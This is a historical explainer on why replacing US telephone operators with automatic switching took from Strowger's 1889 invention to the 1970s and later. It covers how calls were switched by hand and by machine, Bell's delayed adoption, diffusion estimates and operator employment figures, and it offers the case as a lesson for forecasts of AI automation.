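# Why replacing telephone operators with machines took decades, and what that says about forecasts of AI automation

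## What did telephone operators do, and how did a machine do it?

Telephone switching is the work of connecting one caller's line to another's. In the United States, operators did this by hand from 1878, when the first telephone exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do it in 1889, and the first exchange to use his system commercially opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892. AT&T, the country's dominant telephone company, converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

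In 1920 about one in fifty American women with a job was a telephone operator, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a study of what happened to these women when machines replaced them. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the country, and about half of its employees were operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses the company's archives to examine why a machine that existed in 1889 took nearly a century to replace them. Feigenbaum and Gross had artificial intelligence in mind, since many people expect it to replace workers soon and its effects on employment had so far been small.

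### The companies

Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his telephone in 1876. The Bell Telephone Company began business a year later, licensed exchanges in the main cities and bought a manufacturer, Western Electric. Its subsidiary American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) built long-distance lines between the cities and became the parent of the whole group in 1899. The group, known as the Bell System, consisted of AT&T, regional operating companies that each had an exclusive territory, and Western Electric, which made all the equipment.

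After Bell's original patents ran out in 1894, thousands of other companies, known as the independents, entered the business. Some built rival networks in the cities, but most focused on small towns and farming districts that Bell had passed over. They had around half the market by 1907, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), a short history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Bell bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines, and by the early 1930s it served nearly 80% of the country's telephones.

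### A local call by hand

The lines of all the telephone subscribers in a neighbourhood or town met at an exchange, where somebody could join any two lines on request. Each subscriber therefore needed only a single line to the exchange, rather than a wire to every other telephone. A typical exchange served up to 10,000 subscribers. Trunk lines ran between exchanges so that subscribers of one could reach subscribers of another.

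Operators connected calls at a switchboard, a tall panel with a row of operators sitting along it. Each subscriber's line ended at a socket in the panel, called a jack, and had a small lamp. On the shelf in front of her, each operator had pairs of flexible cords, usually seventeen, with a plug on the end of each cord. She connected two people by putting one plug of a pair into the caller's jack and the other into the jack of the person called, which completed a circuit they could talk over.

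The US Bureau of Standards' handbook *Telephone Service* (1921) describes the routine. When a caller in a city lifted the receiver, the lamp for that line lit up at the exchange. The operator who watched it, the "A" operator, put a plug into the caller's jack, pressed a key to connect her headset, and took the number. She then had to find out whether the other line was free. In a large exchange she could not tell by looking, because each line had many jacks along the switchboard, so that every operator who might need it could reach one, and a colleague further down might already have plugged in. She tapped the rim of the jack with the tip of her second plug, and a click in her receiver meant that the line was busy. If she heard nothing, she pushed the plug in and pressed another key to ring the bell. Two lamps on her shelf, one for each cord, went out when the parties picked up and lit again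 when they hung up. She then pulled out the plugs.

Designers could put at most about 10,500 lines within one operator's reach. A big city had many exchanges, so most calls there needed a second operator, the "B" operator. The "A" operator pressed a button that connected her headset with the "B" operator's in the other exchange, and spoke the number. The "B" operator named an idle trunk and tested the wanted line with the same tap. The "A" operator then plugged the caller into the near end of the trunk, while the "B" operator plugged the far end into the called line and rang it. The "A" operator kept control of the call, and when she unplugged at the end, a lamp lit in the other exchange to signal the "B" operator to unplug too. In the largest cities, direct trunks between every pair of exchanges would have cost too much, so a "tandem" operator in between joined two trunks, and a call across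 town could take three operators.

"B" operators handled calls much faster than "A" operators. Erickson (1947), in the US Women's Bureau report *Typical Women's Jobs in the Telephone Industry*, gave peak rates of 200 to 300 calls an hour for an "A" operator, or one every 12 to 18 seconds, and 800 to 1,000 for a "B" operator, or about one every four seconds. The "B" operator did less for each call, and she took calls over her headset only as fast as she could deal with them, whereas the "A" operator's lamps lit whenever customers picked up. The Bureau of Standards' figure for an "A" operator of average skill was 230 calls an hour, counting only the simplest kind, local calls she could complete alone.

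### The rest of the job

Operators also did a good deal of work besides connecting calls. The "A" operator monitored each call and, if the customer paid by time, noted how long it lasted and wrote a ticket for the bill. If the customer paid by the call, she pressed a key that advanced a counter by one. For payphone calls, she checked that the caller put in the right coins and returned them if nobody answered. Several households often shared a "party line", and then she had to ask which of them was calling and ring the right bell at the other end.

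Separate staff handled long-distance calls. In a big city, a recording operator wrote the details on a ticket, which a messenger or a pneumatic tube carried to a line operator. The line operator built up the circuit from town to town with the help of other operators along the route, and timed the conversation. If the lines were full, the customer hung up and waited for her to ring back. Information operators looked up numbers by name or address. Intercept operators took calls to numbers that had changed or no longer existed, and told the caller the right one.

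In an emergency a subscriber only had to pick up the telephone, and the operator would send for the police or a doctor. In the early decades the companies marketed this kind of attention as the point of the service. According to Price, an operator knew her 50 to 100 customers by name. She tried to find people around town when they did not answer at home, took messages, made wake-up calls, and gave out the time, the weather and the sports scores. In a small exchange one woman might do nearly all of this work, while large exchanges divided it among specialists.

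### Strowger's switch

According to an old, unconfirmed industry story, Strowger wanted to get rid of operators because the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and was sending Strowger's customers to her husband. He received a patent in 1891, and the company he formed sold its switches to independent telephone companies. The dial came later. The system described below is the one the Bureau of Standards found in 1921, which was much more refined than the one at La Porte.

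The caller put a finger in the hole for a digit, turned the dial to a metal stop and let go. As the dial sprang back, it interrupted the current in the telephone line, once for a 1, five times for a 5 and ten times for a 0. These interruptions, or pulses, carried the number to the exchange.

At the exchange stood rows of devices built on one plan. Each had an upright shaft with electrical contacts at its lower end, which faced a curved bank of a hundred terminals in ten rows of ten. Electromagnets could lift the shaft one row at a time and turn it one terminal at a time. Engineers called the system "step-by-step" for this reason. In an exchange with four-digit numbers, a call to 3462 went like this:

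1. The caller lifted the receiver, and a small switch belonging to that line connected it to a free device called a first selector.
2. The caller dialled 3, and three pulses lifted the selector's shaft to the third row. All the terminals in that row led to second selectors for numbers beginning with 3. The shaft then turned by itself, past any terminals already in use, and stopped at the first free one. It finished before the caller could dial again.
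3. The caller dialled 4. The second selector rose to its fourth row, where the terminals led to the hundred lines from 3400 to 3499, and again the shaft turned until it found a free path.
4. The caller dialled 6 and 2. The last device, called a connector, used both digits: six pulses lifted its shaft to the sixth row, and two more turned it to the second terminal, which was line 3462.

The connector then tested electrically whether the line was busy. If it was, the caller heard a buzzing tone. If not, the connector rang the bell, stopped ringing when the other person answered, and joined the two lines. When the caller hung up, the selectors dropped back to their resting positions and were free for the next call.

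A longer number needed only another selector in the chain. In a city with several exchanges, the first digit or two picked out the exchange. But this took a lot of machinery. To allow ten simultaneous calls for every hundred lines, an exchange of 10,000 lines needed 1,000 first selectors, 1,000 second selectors and 1,000 connectors, plus a switch for every subscriber.

### What the machine left to people

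The Bureau of Standards' account shows what became of each of the operator's duties in an automatic exchange of 1921.

| Duty | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Answering the caller's signal | Machine |
| Taking the number | The caller, by dialling it |
| Finding and testing the other line, ringing, joining, disconnecting | Machine |
| Counting local calls for the bill | Machine on individual lines; operator on party lines that paid by the call |
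| Handling payphone coins | Machine at some telephones, operator at others |
| Calls to and from rural lines | Mostly operator, though newer equipment handled some |
| Long-distance calls, with their timing and tickets | Operator |
| Directory information | Operator |
| Changed or discontinued numbers | Operator, after the machine had diverted the call to her |
| Helping callers in difficulty | Operator, whom the caller reached by dialling 0 or a short code |

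An automatic exchange still had a switchboard staffed by women. The machine had taken over only a few of the operators' tasks, but those tasks had made up most of the labour. AT&T's engineers estimated in 1917 that automatic equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. The remaining operators needed more training and experience than before because they handled the complicated calls.

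With the automatic system, customers dialed the number themselves instead of telling it to an operator. Bell managers held this against the system for years. Milton Mueller, a scholar of communications policy whom Price interviewed, also says that dialing made customers do some of the work.

### What "automating" a telephone operator could mean

Replacing telephone operators with machines can mean replacing a task, a job or an occupation. A task is a single piece of work, such as connecting a local call. A job is the set of tasks an employer gives one worker. An "A" operator in a city exchange answered and connected calls, watched the lamps, timed calls and wrote tickets. An occupation is all the jobs of one kind, across all employers. Telephone operators also worked at private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large firms, which a city's automatic exchange did not replace.

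Strowger's switch automated a task, and when an exchange installed it, most of the "A" operators' jobs there disappeared. The occupation lasted much longer, and for a time it grew. Price gives about 178,000 operators in 1920 and about 342,000 in the middle of the century, while the Bell System was installing the machines as fast as depression and war allowed.

The claim that a machine "can" do a person's work is similarly ambiguous. In the weakest sense, technical feasibility, it means that a machine can do the task at all, whatever the cost or quality. A machine did this for telephone switching at La Porte in 1892.

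Performance parity also requires the machine to match the human on speed, accuracy and cost in the setting where it would be used. By Feigenbaum and Gross's account, automatic switching reached this point in Bell's large city exchanges only in about 1917, when it equalled the operators on connection times and errors and the company's engineers began to expect savings. The setting matters because some country exchanges had too few calls to pay for an operator through the night, so the alternative to a machine was often no night service at all. A few independent companies in such places bought Strowger's equipment many years before Bell thought it good enough for a city.

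Most forecasts of automation are really about economic substitution, which means that companies use machines in place of workers because it is profitable. In the Bell System, this began in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and went ahead one exchange at a time. In 1930, some thirteen years after Bell's engineers had judged the machine ready for large cities, about two-thirds of Bell's telephones still had no dial.

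## How long did the replacement take?

Strowger invented his switch in March 1889, and the Bell System closed its last manual exchange about ninety years later, in June 1978. Bell had no automatic exchanges for the first thirty of those years and probably very few manual ones in the last ten or so. Most of its customers changed over in a much shorter period in between.

### From 1889 to 1978

Strowger received his patent in 1891, and the exchange at La Porte opened on 3 November 1892. Other independent companies adopted the machine slowly. According to Price, about 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers had automatic service in 1910. The 11 million figure looks too high, because the industry censuses that Feigenbaum and Gross tabulate give 6.1 million telephones in 1907 and 8.7 million in 1912. On either count, fewer than one in twenty had automatic service.

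Bell began its own trials in 1902. In 1904 its engineers studied the Strowger exchanges that independents were running in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and two Massachusetts cities, and from 1907 they tested automatic equipment almost continuously. In 1917 the engineering department recommended adopting automatic equipment, but only for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. It recommended keeping operators in smaller cities with a single exchange. The regional companies made the final decision for each exchange and typically took two or three years to prepare each one. The Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company installed Bell's first dial telephones in Norfolk in November 1919.

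Price gives a later start, writing that Bell only began planning for automation in 1919, installed its "first fully automated office" on 10 December 1921, and reached a large city in 1922. Price does not name the 1921 exchange. Both dates could be right if Norfolk was not fully automatic, or if Price's source left out exchanges with another manufacturer's machines. Norfolk is the better starting point for measuring Bell's delay because customers there were already dialling their own calls, though the choice changes the result by only two years.

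Installation sped up during the 1920s. Feigenbaum and Gross searched newspapers and company records for the first cutover in each of about 3,000 American cities and towns. They found 29 before 1920, nearly all by independent companies, then 62 from 1921 to 1925 and 114 from 1926 to 1930. By 1930, 32% of Bell's telephones had dials. Bell planned few new cutovers during the Depression, and the count fell to 67 in the first half of the 1930s and 60 in the second. Even so, the share of Bell telephones with dials reached 60% in 1940. During the Second World War the government restricted the use of copper, and new installations practically stopped. Feigenbaum and Gross consider both interruptions too short to explain why the rest of the replacement took so long.

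In 1940 Rose Sullivan warned a congressional committee that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". At that point, nearly nine in ten cities and towns in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had not had a cutover. Dial telephones were concentrated in the larger cities. Smaller towns, where the machines saved less money, mostly switched later.

Bell's last manual exchange was on Santa Catalina Island, off the coast of California, which had about 2,000 inhabitants. Pacific Bell started dial service there at midnight on 4 June 1978. By then the Bell System had been installing electronic exchanges for thirteen years. According to an online post in *Manual and Magneto Phone Systems*, the island went straight from its switchboard to an electronic switch. If so, it skipped the electromechanical switches, such as Strowger's, that had replaced operators almost everywhere else.

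### How the dates change the answer

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Invention (1889) | Last Bell manual exchange (1978) | 89 |
| Invention (1889) | First Bell dial exchange (1919) | 30 |
| First commercial exchange (1892) | First Bell dial exchange (1919) | 27 |
| Bell engineers' recommendation (1917) | First Bell dial exchange (1919) | 2 |
| First Bell dial exchange (1919) | Half of Bell telephones on dial (about 1936) | about 17 |
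| First Bell dial exchange (1919) | Last Bell manual exchange (1978) | 59 |

The date for half of Bell's telephones is an estimate from the figures for 1930 and 1940. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic one:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here p is the share of telephones on dial in year t, m is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. The formula implies that ln(p / (1 − p)) rises by k every year, so two points are enough to find both unknowns:

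1. For 1930, ln(0.32 / 0.68) = −0.754.
2. For 1940, ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405.
3. The rise over ten years is 1.159, so k is about 0.116.
4. The value reaches zero, which means one half, 0.754 / 0.116 = 6.5 years after 1930, or around the middle of 1936.

That is a little under 17 years after Norfolk. A straight line between the two figures gives almost the same date. But installations slowed in the later 1930s, so Bell may have reached 50% a year or two earlier. The curve also fits the beginning badly, because it puts 13% of Bell's telephones on dial in November 1919, when the company was opening its first dial exchange.

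The curve gives about 94% in 1960 and 98% in 1972. This is only an extrapolation and ignores the wartime halt, but it agrees with an AT&T executive's expectation in the early 1960s that dial telephones would reach almost 100% within a few years. So converting the last few per cent of telephones probably took close to twenty of the 59 years.

The ninety-year figure covers the period from the invention of a device that could not have served a city to the conversion of an island of 2,000 people. It is the right measure of how long a technology can take to reach every user. For how quickly a large company replaces workers once the machine is good enough, a better starting point is 1917 or 1919. Counted from either year, Bell took less than twenty years to convert half its telephones.

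### Manual exchanges after 1978

The Catalina cutover ended manual local service only in the Bell System. Several independent companies kept their switchboards longer, and some of their customers still called the operator by turning a crank on the telephone.

Grand River, Iowa, converted on 6 December 1980, more than twenty months after residents voted 121 to 73 for the change. Iowa Backroads' *Welcome Sign (Grand River, Iowa)* describes it as the next-to-last town in the country to give up crank telephones. Long-distance operators elsewhere often did not know how to reach the town because the directory listed its switchboard only as "0006".

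Bryant Pond, Maine, kept its hand-cranked phones until 1983. Elden Hathaway and his wife Barbara ran the exchange from their home, and in 1981 he decided to retire and sold the company to a neighbouring one that planned to install dials. The Christian Science Monitor's *Last US hand-crank phone system may be disconnected* reported in 1982 that 72% of the subscribers contacted in a poll wanted to keep the cranks and only 10% wanted dials. They liked having an operator who would break into a conversation to announce an important call, or forward their calls to a friend's house. The state's utilities commission voted two to one to allow the conversion, although it agreed that service would get worse. Hathaway himself doubted that the old system could make money, because he and his wife had put most of their earnings back into it, partly to collect old parts. According to the Bangor Daily News'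 *Maine’s hand-crank phones remembered*, the switchboard went out of use at 2:12 p.m. on 11 October 1983.

The Maine State Museum calls Bryant Pond's the last commercial switchboard in the United States, but the Los Angeles Times (1989) found operators in Salmon, Idaho, still connecting calls to hand-cranked telephones six years after it closed. The line, at Shoup, served a country store and about seventeen other year-round residents of a river canyon. The Seattle Times' *Cut Off* (1990) reported that it was disconnected in July 1990.

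Replacing manual local service across the United States took 94 years from Strowger's invention if Bryant Pond had the last manual exchange, or 101 if Shoup did. *Communications Week*, a trade journal, believed that Shoup's switch was the last manually operated one in the country. Readers of TELECOM Digest, an online newsletter, had already objected to similar claims because Shoup had a single shared line and therefore, they argued, no exchange. Manual service may have continued after 1990, since an official of the California Telephone Association said in 1991 that some rural areas still had manual switchboards.

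### Long-distance calls and billing

By 1978, few of the country's operators still connected local calls. The others handled long-distance calls and directory enquiries, or worked at private switchboards.

Operators set up the circuit for each long-distance call and wrote the ticket used to bill it. The counters that dial exchanges used for local calls recorded only how many calls a line had made, so they could not replace the ticket. Customers could dial their own long-distance calls only where machines both found the route and kept the billing record.

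This change was under way by the early 1960s, but people in the industry did not expect it to cost many jobs. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes a 1964 book by Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, an economist at Barnard College, which cites an executive vice-president of AT&T. The executive expected customers to dial more and more of their long-distance calls, and still thought the company would need about as many operators as before, perhaps more. Baker agreed that the decline might be nearly over. She listed the calls that no machine seemed likely to handle completely in the foreseeable future, among them:

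- person-to-person calls, which the caller paid for only if a particular person came to the telephone
- calls charged to a credit card
- long-distance calls from payphones
- conference calls
- calls to ships and vehicles
- emergencies and requests for information

In 1965, the Bell System installed its first permanent electronic exchange, in Succasunna, New Jersey. By Price's figures, the number of telephone company operators fell from somewhat under 250,000 in 1960 to 40,000 in 1984. Automating local switching can explain only a small part of that fall. If the logistic estimate is roughly right, only about 6% of Bell's telephones were still manual in 1960, so most of the roughly 200,000 lost jobs must have been in long-distance work and the kinds of assistance that Baker thought safe.

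A small company in Kerman, California, a farming town of 5,400 people, went through the same change later and more slowly. An Associated Press story from April 1991, which TELECOM Digest reprinted under the title *Pulling the Last Plug* (1991), describes the final week of its manual switchboard. Customers already dialled most long-distance calls themselves. They dialled zero to reach the switchboard, mainly for credit-card calls and for collect calls, which the recipient paid for. The operator plugged one cord into the caller's line and another into a line out of town, and dialled the number herself. Over the years the company had added computer functions to the switchboard, including call recording and billing.

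Kerman's operators were still handling 1,000 to 2,000 long-distance calls a day and about 300 requests for information. The new computerised switchboard replaced four manual ones and needed only one person at a time. All eight operators stayed with the company, either moving to other work or taking on extra duties.

Self-dialling removed the routine calls, automatic recording removed the tickets, and computerised switchboards let fewer people handle the calls that remained. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the national decline, because companies introduced them over the same decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* did not mention connecting ordinary calls in its description of a telephone operator's job. It described the work as looking up directory information and helping with special billing requests, along with some emergency calls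 and some help for children and disabled people.

### How many operators there were

The number of telephone operators kept rising for decades after 1920, the year many accounts give as its peak, although the published totals do not all cover the same group of workers. Daugherty, writing for History.com, gives the number of women working as operators nationwide, apparently for any employer. Feigenbaum and Gross use census records for the telephone industry alone, which leaves out private switchboards. According to Conversable Economist, the often-quoted total for 1950 includes the Bell System and some of the independents. The latest official count is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which also published an earlier one in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*.

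| Year | Operators | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 88,000 | Women, apparently with any employer | Daugherty |
| 1920 | 178,000 | Women, apparently with any employer | Daugherty |
| 1920 | about 140,000 | Telephone industry | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1930 | 235,000 | Women, apparently with any employer | Daugherty |
| 1930 | nearly 190,000 | Telephone industry | Feigenbaum and Gross |
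| 1950 | 342,000 | Bell and some independents | Conversable Economist |
| 1960 | under 250,000 | Probably telephone companies | Price |
| 1984 | 40,000 | Telecommunications industry | Conversable Economist |
| 2002 | 46,420 | "Telephone operators" in the official job survey | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2011 | 14,890 | Same | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2025 | 3,430 | Same | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

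The number of telephone operators rose by about a third between 1920 and 1930 in both series that cover those years. The usual comparison of 178,000 in 1920 with 342,000 in 1950 understates the growth, because the 1920 figure seems to include private switchboards and the 1950 figure does not. Within the telephone industry, the number rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in 1950.

Operators did peak around 1920 as a share of some groups of workers. They made up 54% of the telephone industry's workers in 1910, 65% in 1920 and 55% in 1930. Bell hired mainly young, white, American-born women, and the share of employed women in that group who worked as operators in the industry fell from a peak of about 4% to less than 1.5% in 1940. These declines may be where the idea of a peak in 1920 comes from.

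The telephone companies had 208,000 female employees of all kinds in 1922, before most of the cutovers. They had 243,000 in 1927 and 203,000 in 1937. Between 1922 and 1937 the number of women employed per million calls fell from 8.4 to 6.1, but the number of calls rose by more than a third, from 24.6 billion a year to 33.6 billion. Rising demand had almost cancelled out the saving in labour.

Private switchboards are the least certain part of the total. Conversable Economist estimates that offices, factories, hotels and apartment buildings had about another million operators in 1950, and concludes that one working woman in thirteen was an operator. The post gives no source for the million, which is many times what the gap between the two series for 1920 and 1930 suggests. Telephone company operators alone were about one working woman in fifty in 1950, the same proportion as in 1920.

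The official figures since 2002 do not continue the older ones. They show 46,420 operators in 2002, more than the 40,000 of 1984, most likely because the coverage differs, since nothing suggests that the occupation grew in between. The survey also has a separate, larger category for people who work at switchboards inside organisations or for answering services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* lists 194,980 of them. By May 2025 there were 34,280, still ten times the number of telephone operators.

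## Why did the Bell System wait until 1919?

Thirty years passed between Strowger's invention and Bell's first dial exchange. Bell's engineers attributed the delay to the machine, which they judged unable, for most of that time, to connect calls in a large city as well or as cheaply as operators could. Price, drawing on historians of the industry, gives more weight to what Bell's managers wanted, because independent companies had been running automatic exchanges since 1892.

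### The machine of 1892

The inventors Connolly and McTighe patented a "girlless" telephone system in 1879, before Strowger developed his, according to *Common Control Telephone Switching Systems* (1952), a Bell Laboratories paper. Strowger's system was the first to go into commercial use, and it worked, but it served a small town.

The Bureau of Standards judged in 1921 that the basic device had suited small communities from the start, but that engineers had needed many years and many additional devices to make it fit for a large city. They redesigned it in about 1905 to run on a single battery at the exchange, as the newer manual exchanges did, and later stopped sending its signals through the earth. The Bureau considered automatic switching "a real competitor" in quality of service only after these changes.

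Meanwhile the operators' equipment kept getting better. In 1887 the larger exchanges began to adopt the multiple switchboard, which put every line within reach of every operator. Between 1896 and 1898 three large exchanges switched to a common battery, which also powered the signal lamps on the switchboard. Nearly all the other large exchanges followed within a few years, and each operator could then handle many more calls. A machine that might have matched the switchboard of 1892 would have had to compete with a much faster one ten years later.

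### Bell's own trials

Price writes that Strowger offered his technology to Bell, which decided against it and did not reply. In 1900 the authorities in Springfield, Massachusetts, were considering an application from the Hampden Automatic Telephone Company, which wanted to compete with Bell there. Purple Motes' *Bell System response to automatic telephony* (2010) recounts that Bell's expert, Isaiah Farnham, testified that he had studied the 300 relevant patents and concluded that automatic telephony was not practical. The automatic exchange at La Porte had opened more than seven years earlier. Farnham was trying to keep a competitor out of Springfield, so his testimony is poor evidence of whether automatic telephony was practical.

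Engineers inside the company were taking automatic switching more seriously. The fullest account is in an earlier version of Feigenbaum and Gross's study of Bell's delay. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022) relies heavily on a 1937 company history by Freeman, an AT&T employee. Bell's research was slow until about 1900, when one of the regional companies became interested. Engineers then developed an automatic exchange for 100 lines, and a few dozen Bell exchanges bought it. The trials failed, and Freeman concluded that dial technology was not yet advanced enough to justify the equipment.

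In 1903 the engineers produced a system for 10,000 lines, the size of a full city exchange. Freeman concluded that it "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual". A year later AT&T's chief engineer called the future of automatic exchanges in the Bell companies "more or less uncertain". The company also worried about customers using a complicated system without a skilled operator to supervise them.

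From 1907, Bell's engineers ran laboratory tests, field studies and cost comparisons almost continuously. The largest trial began in Newark, New Jersey, in 1913, and another followed in Wilmington, Delaware, in 1917. Bancroft Gherardi, AT&T's chief engineer, and his colleague Harry Charlesworth described the Newark trial in the company magazine Bell Telephone News (1920). Bell installed enough machinery there for three complete exchanges but did not give customers dials. Customers still told an operator the number, which she entered on a set of keys, and the machine connected the call.

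This let the engineers test the equipment without asking the public to change its habits, but it also meant the trial could not show whether ordinary customers could be trusted to dial, which was one of the company's main doubts. Bell could learn about that from the independents' exchanges, which it observed, and from several automatic exchanges it had acquired along with the companies that owned them.

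Around 1917, Bell's own engineers, who had also developed the manual system, found that automatic switching had caught up with operators on speed and errors. But they were informing colleagues who had to decide what to buy, so their finding is more trustworthy than what Farnham told the authorities in Springfield.

### What a large city required

Gherardi and Charlesworth used New York to explain why the work had taken so long. The city had nearly a million telephones in about ninety exchanges, and they expected both numbers to more than double within twenty years. Every customer had to be able to reach every other one promptly. Many calls within the city cost extra, so somebody had to supervise them and write billing tickets. Party lines, payphones and private switchboards all needed special arrangements. A machine had to handle enough of this work to pay for itself by replacing operators.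 The two engineers conceded that simpler systems might do well in small and medium-sized cities.

Strowger's switch had two weaknesses in a place like New York. Each digit moved a switch directly, so the number the customer dialled also fixed the route of the call. And each selector could choose among only the ten outgoing paths in one row. If those ten were busy, the call failed, even if other paths to the same exchange were free. A hundred trunks shared by all callers can carry more calls than ten separate groups of ten, because each caller can use any free trunk. Telephone World's *Western Electric Panel Telephone Switching Systems*, an enthusiasts' history, reports that Bell found step-by-step switches such as Strowger's unsuitable where very many calls were in progress at once.

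For the largest cities, Bell built a different machine, the panel system. According to Telephone Tribute, another site on telephone history, the name came from its terminals, which formed a flat panel about three feet long and 14 inches high. Each panel had 300 insulated metal strips, three for each line or trunk, so it could serve 100 lines or trunks. Five panels stood one above another, and vertical rods with electrical contacts moved up and down in front of them, so one rod could reach any of 500 lines. Constantly turning rollers drove the rods, whereas Strowger's shafts moved one step for each pulse from the dial.

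The more important change was a device called the sender, which stored the number. Gherardi and Charlesworth followed a call to PENnsylvania 5280, in which the first three letters stood for the exchange:

1. The caller lifted the receiver. A line finder moved to the caller's line, and another switch connected it to an idle sender. The caller heard a dial tone.
2. The caller dialled P, E, N, 5, 2, 8 and 0. The sender recorded the pulses and translated them into instructions for the other switches, which did not count in tens.
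3. A district selector found a free trunk to the Pennsylvania exchange. If the city had too many groups of trunks for one selector to reach, a second one, the office selector, completed the choice.
4. At the Pennsylvania exchange, an incoming selector found the right group of 500 lines, and a final selector found line 5280 within it.
5. The final selector tested the line, then either started the ringing or returned a busy signal.

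The engineers could now lay out the trunks between exchanges however they liked, because the sender determined the route. They also arranged for a maintenance worker to take up the call if a caller stopped partway through a number, and for the machine to pass the caller to an operator if the line they wanted was out of order. In *Discussion at Midwinter convention* (1923), the printed debate on a paper about the system by the engineers Craft, Morehouse and Charlesworth, Frank B. Jewett described a trend toward machinery for "functions which ordinarily require human intelligence".

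The new exchanges also had to work with the old ones. Bell planned to install the machines only where it needed more capacity or had to replace a worn-out switchboard, so a city would have both kinds of exchange for years. *Machine Switching Telephone System for Large Metropolitan Areas* (1923) described how to introduce the system gradually.

When a dial customer called someone on a manual exchange, a lamp lit in front of the "B" operator there. She pressed a key, and the number appeared before her in lights. If several calls arrived together, the equipment stored them and displayed them in turn. For calls from a manual exchange to a dial exchange, the "A" operator used ten buttons to enter the number directly into the distant machine. To save money, Bell didn't install the buttons if her switchboard was due for replacement soon or she had few calls to dial exchanges. In those cases, she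 told the number to an operator at the dial exchange, who keyed it in.

An independent company opening a new exchange could avoid much of this by giving every customer a dial from the first day. Bell also refused to connect with many of its rivals, so their exchanges didn't have to work with Bell's switchboards. That may be why independents could run automatic exchanges in Chicago by 1904, when Bell's engineers still had no automatic system they thought suitable for a very large city.

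The panel system does not explain the whole wait, because Bell's first dial exchange did not use it. Gherardi and Charlesworth wrote in April 1920 that the first panel installations would enter service early in 1921, but the Norfolk exchange had opened in November 1919, so it must have used a different system. That was probably step-by-step, since Telephone World dates Bell's first use of step-by-step equipment to the late 1910s. Telephone World also places the first panel exchange in Omaha in the early 1920s, and this may be the "first fully automated office" that Price dates to December 1921. Bell's first dial customers therefore probably used a descendant of the machine that Bell's managers had turned down almost thirty years before.

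### The case that Bell could have started sooner

If the Norfolk exchange used Strowger's principle, Bell could perhaps have opened a similar one ten years earlier. The Bureau of Standards thought the machine competitive with operators soon after 1905. Feigenbaum and Gross note that Britain and Australia each opened a first automatic exchange in 1912. By 1917 American independents had a quarter century of experience with automatic service. They promoted it as cheaper and more private, since no operator could listen in. They also said it avoided operators' mistakes, which customers sometimes blamed for wrong numbers and missed calls.

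In its early decades, Bell regarded the telephone as a personal service, more like having an assistant than having a water supply. To attract and keep the middle-class women it wanted as operators, it provided libraries, athletic clubs, free lunches and, in large cities, dormitories for the night shift. Managers believed that a machine could not match an operator's flexibility and intelligence. They installed automatic equipment in some small markets, but only as a stopgap until there were enough customers to justify an operator.

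The other objection was that dialling gave customers part of the operator's work, whereas Bell, according to Mueller, wanted telephoning to be as easy as possible. Venus Green's article *Goodbye Central* (1995), a history of the Bell System from 1878 to 1921, links automation in its subtitle to the decline of "personal service". If Bell was selling attention, a machine that connected calls just as quickly was not an equal substitute for an operator.

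Kenneth Lipartito, a historian of the telephone industry, also argues in *Component innovation* (1994) that the companies' own investment decisions, rather than the state of the machine alone, set the pace of automation. They had to make those decisions before anyone could show whether the new switches were better than the old ones. He describes the Bell System of 1920 as a compromise that gave some customers a service they valued highly but responded weakly to the needs of others. Bell quickly developed whatever fitted its existing system and was inflexible about uses of the technology that did not.

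Lipartito told Price that Bell's strategy in the competitive years focused on the big cities. This helps to explain why managers paid so little attention to a machine that first succeeded in the countryside. It also partly excuses them, since the machine was weakest in the cities.

The main problem with this reading is that most independents kept their operators too. In 1910, eighteen years after La Porte, about 300,000 telephones were automatic, or about 4% of the country's total. The independents had somewhat under half of all telephones, so fewer than one in ten of theirs were automatic. These companies had no tradition of Bell service to protect, they could buy the machines freely, and many were desperate for an advantage over Bell. If the machines had been clearly cheaper or better in most places, far more independents would have used them.

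The later failure of many independents is little evidence of whether Bell's managers had judged the automatic switch correctly. Price attributes the failures mainly to Bell's control of long-distance lines. A company without good long-distance service could lose its customers however it connected their local calls. Lipartito similarly argues that the organisations quickest to adopt automatic switching were not the ones with the attributes for long-term survival.

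### What changed in the 1910s

Freeman listed three pressures on Bell in the late 1910s: operators' wages were rising sharply, it was hard to hire and keep enough operators, and manual service was complex. Feigenbaum and Gross consider complexity the most important.

The work of connecting calls in a city grew faster than the number of customers. As exchanges multiplied, operators had to learn more exchange names, reach more of the switchboard and pass more calls through trunks. Calls took longer and went wrong more often, and the company needed more operators and had to train them better. At a Bell technical conference in 1916, an engineer argued that the company had to proceed with machine switching to meet "the service requirements of the future". Operators were still doing well enough, but he did not expect them to keep up.

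Gherardi made his recommendation the following year. He compared the two methods on speed, accuracy, cost, versatility and customer sentiment, and considered how severe what he called the "labor problem" was. His department expected machines to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80%. He advised the regional companies to adopt the machine for local service in large cities with several exchanges, where savings looked likely.

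Orbach described one cause of the labour problem in a 1930 memorandum that Feigenbaum and Gross found in AT&T's records. Bell's need for operators had been growing faster than the population, although this did not make hiring difficult until the decade after 1910. He wrote that if the growth had continued, Bell would within a few years have needed most of the available young women.

That was an exaggeration. At the peak, operators in the telephone industry were about 4% of employed women in the group from which Bell mainly recruited. If the share had doubled every ten years from 1920, it would have reached only 16% by 1940. Bell could also have recruited from a wider group. Feigenbaum and Gross observe that the company partly caused the shortage itself, though they think growth on this scale would have strained even a larger group.

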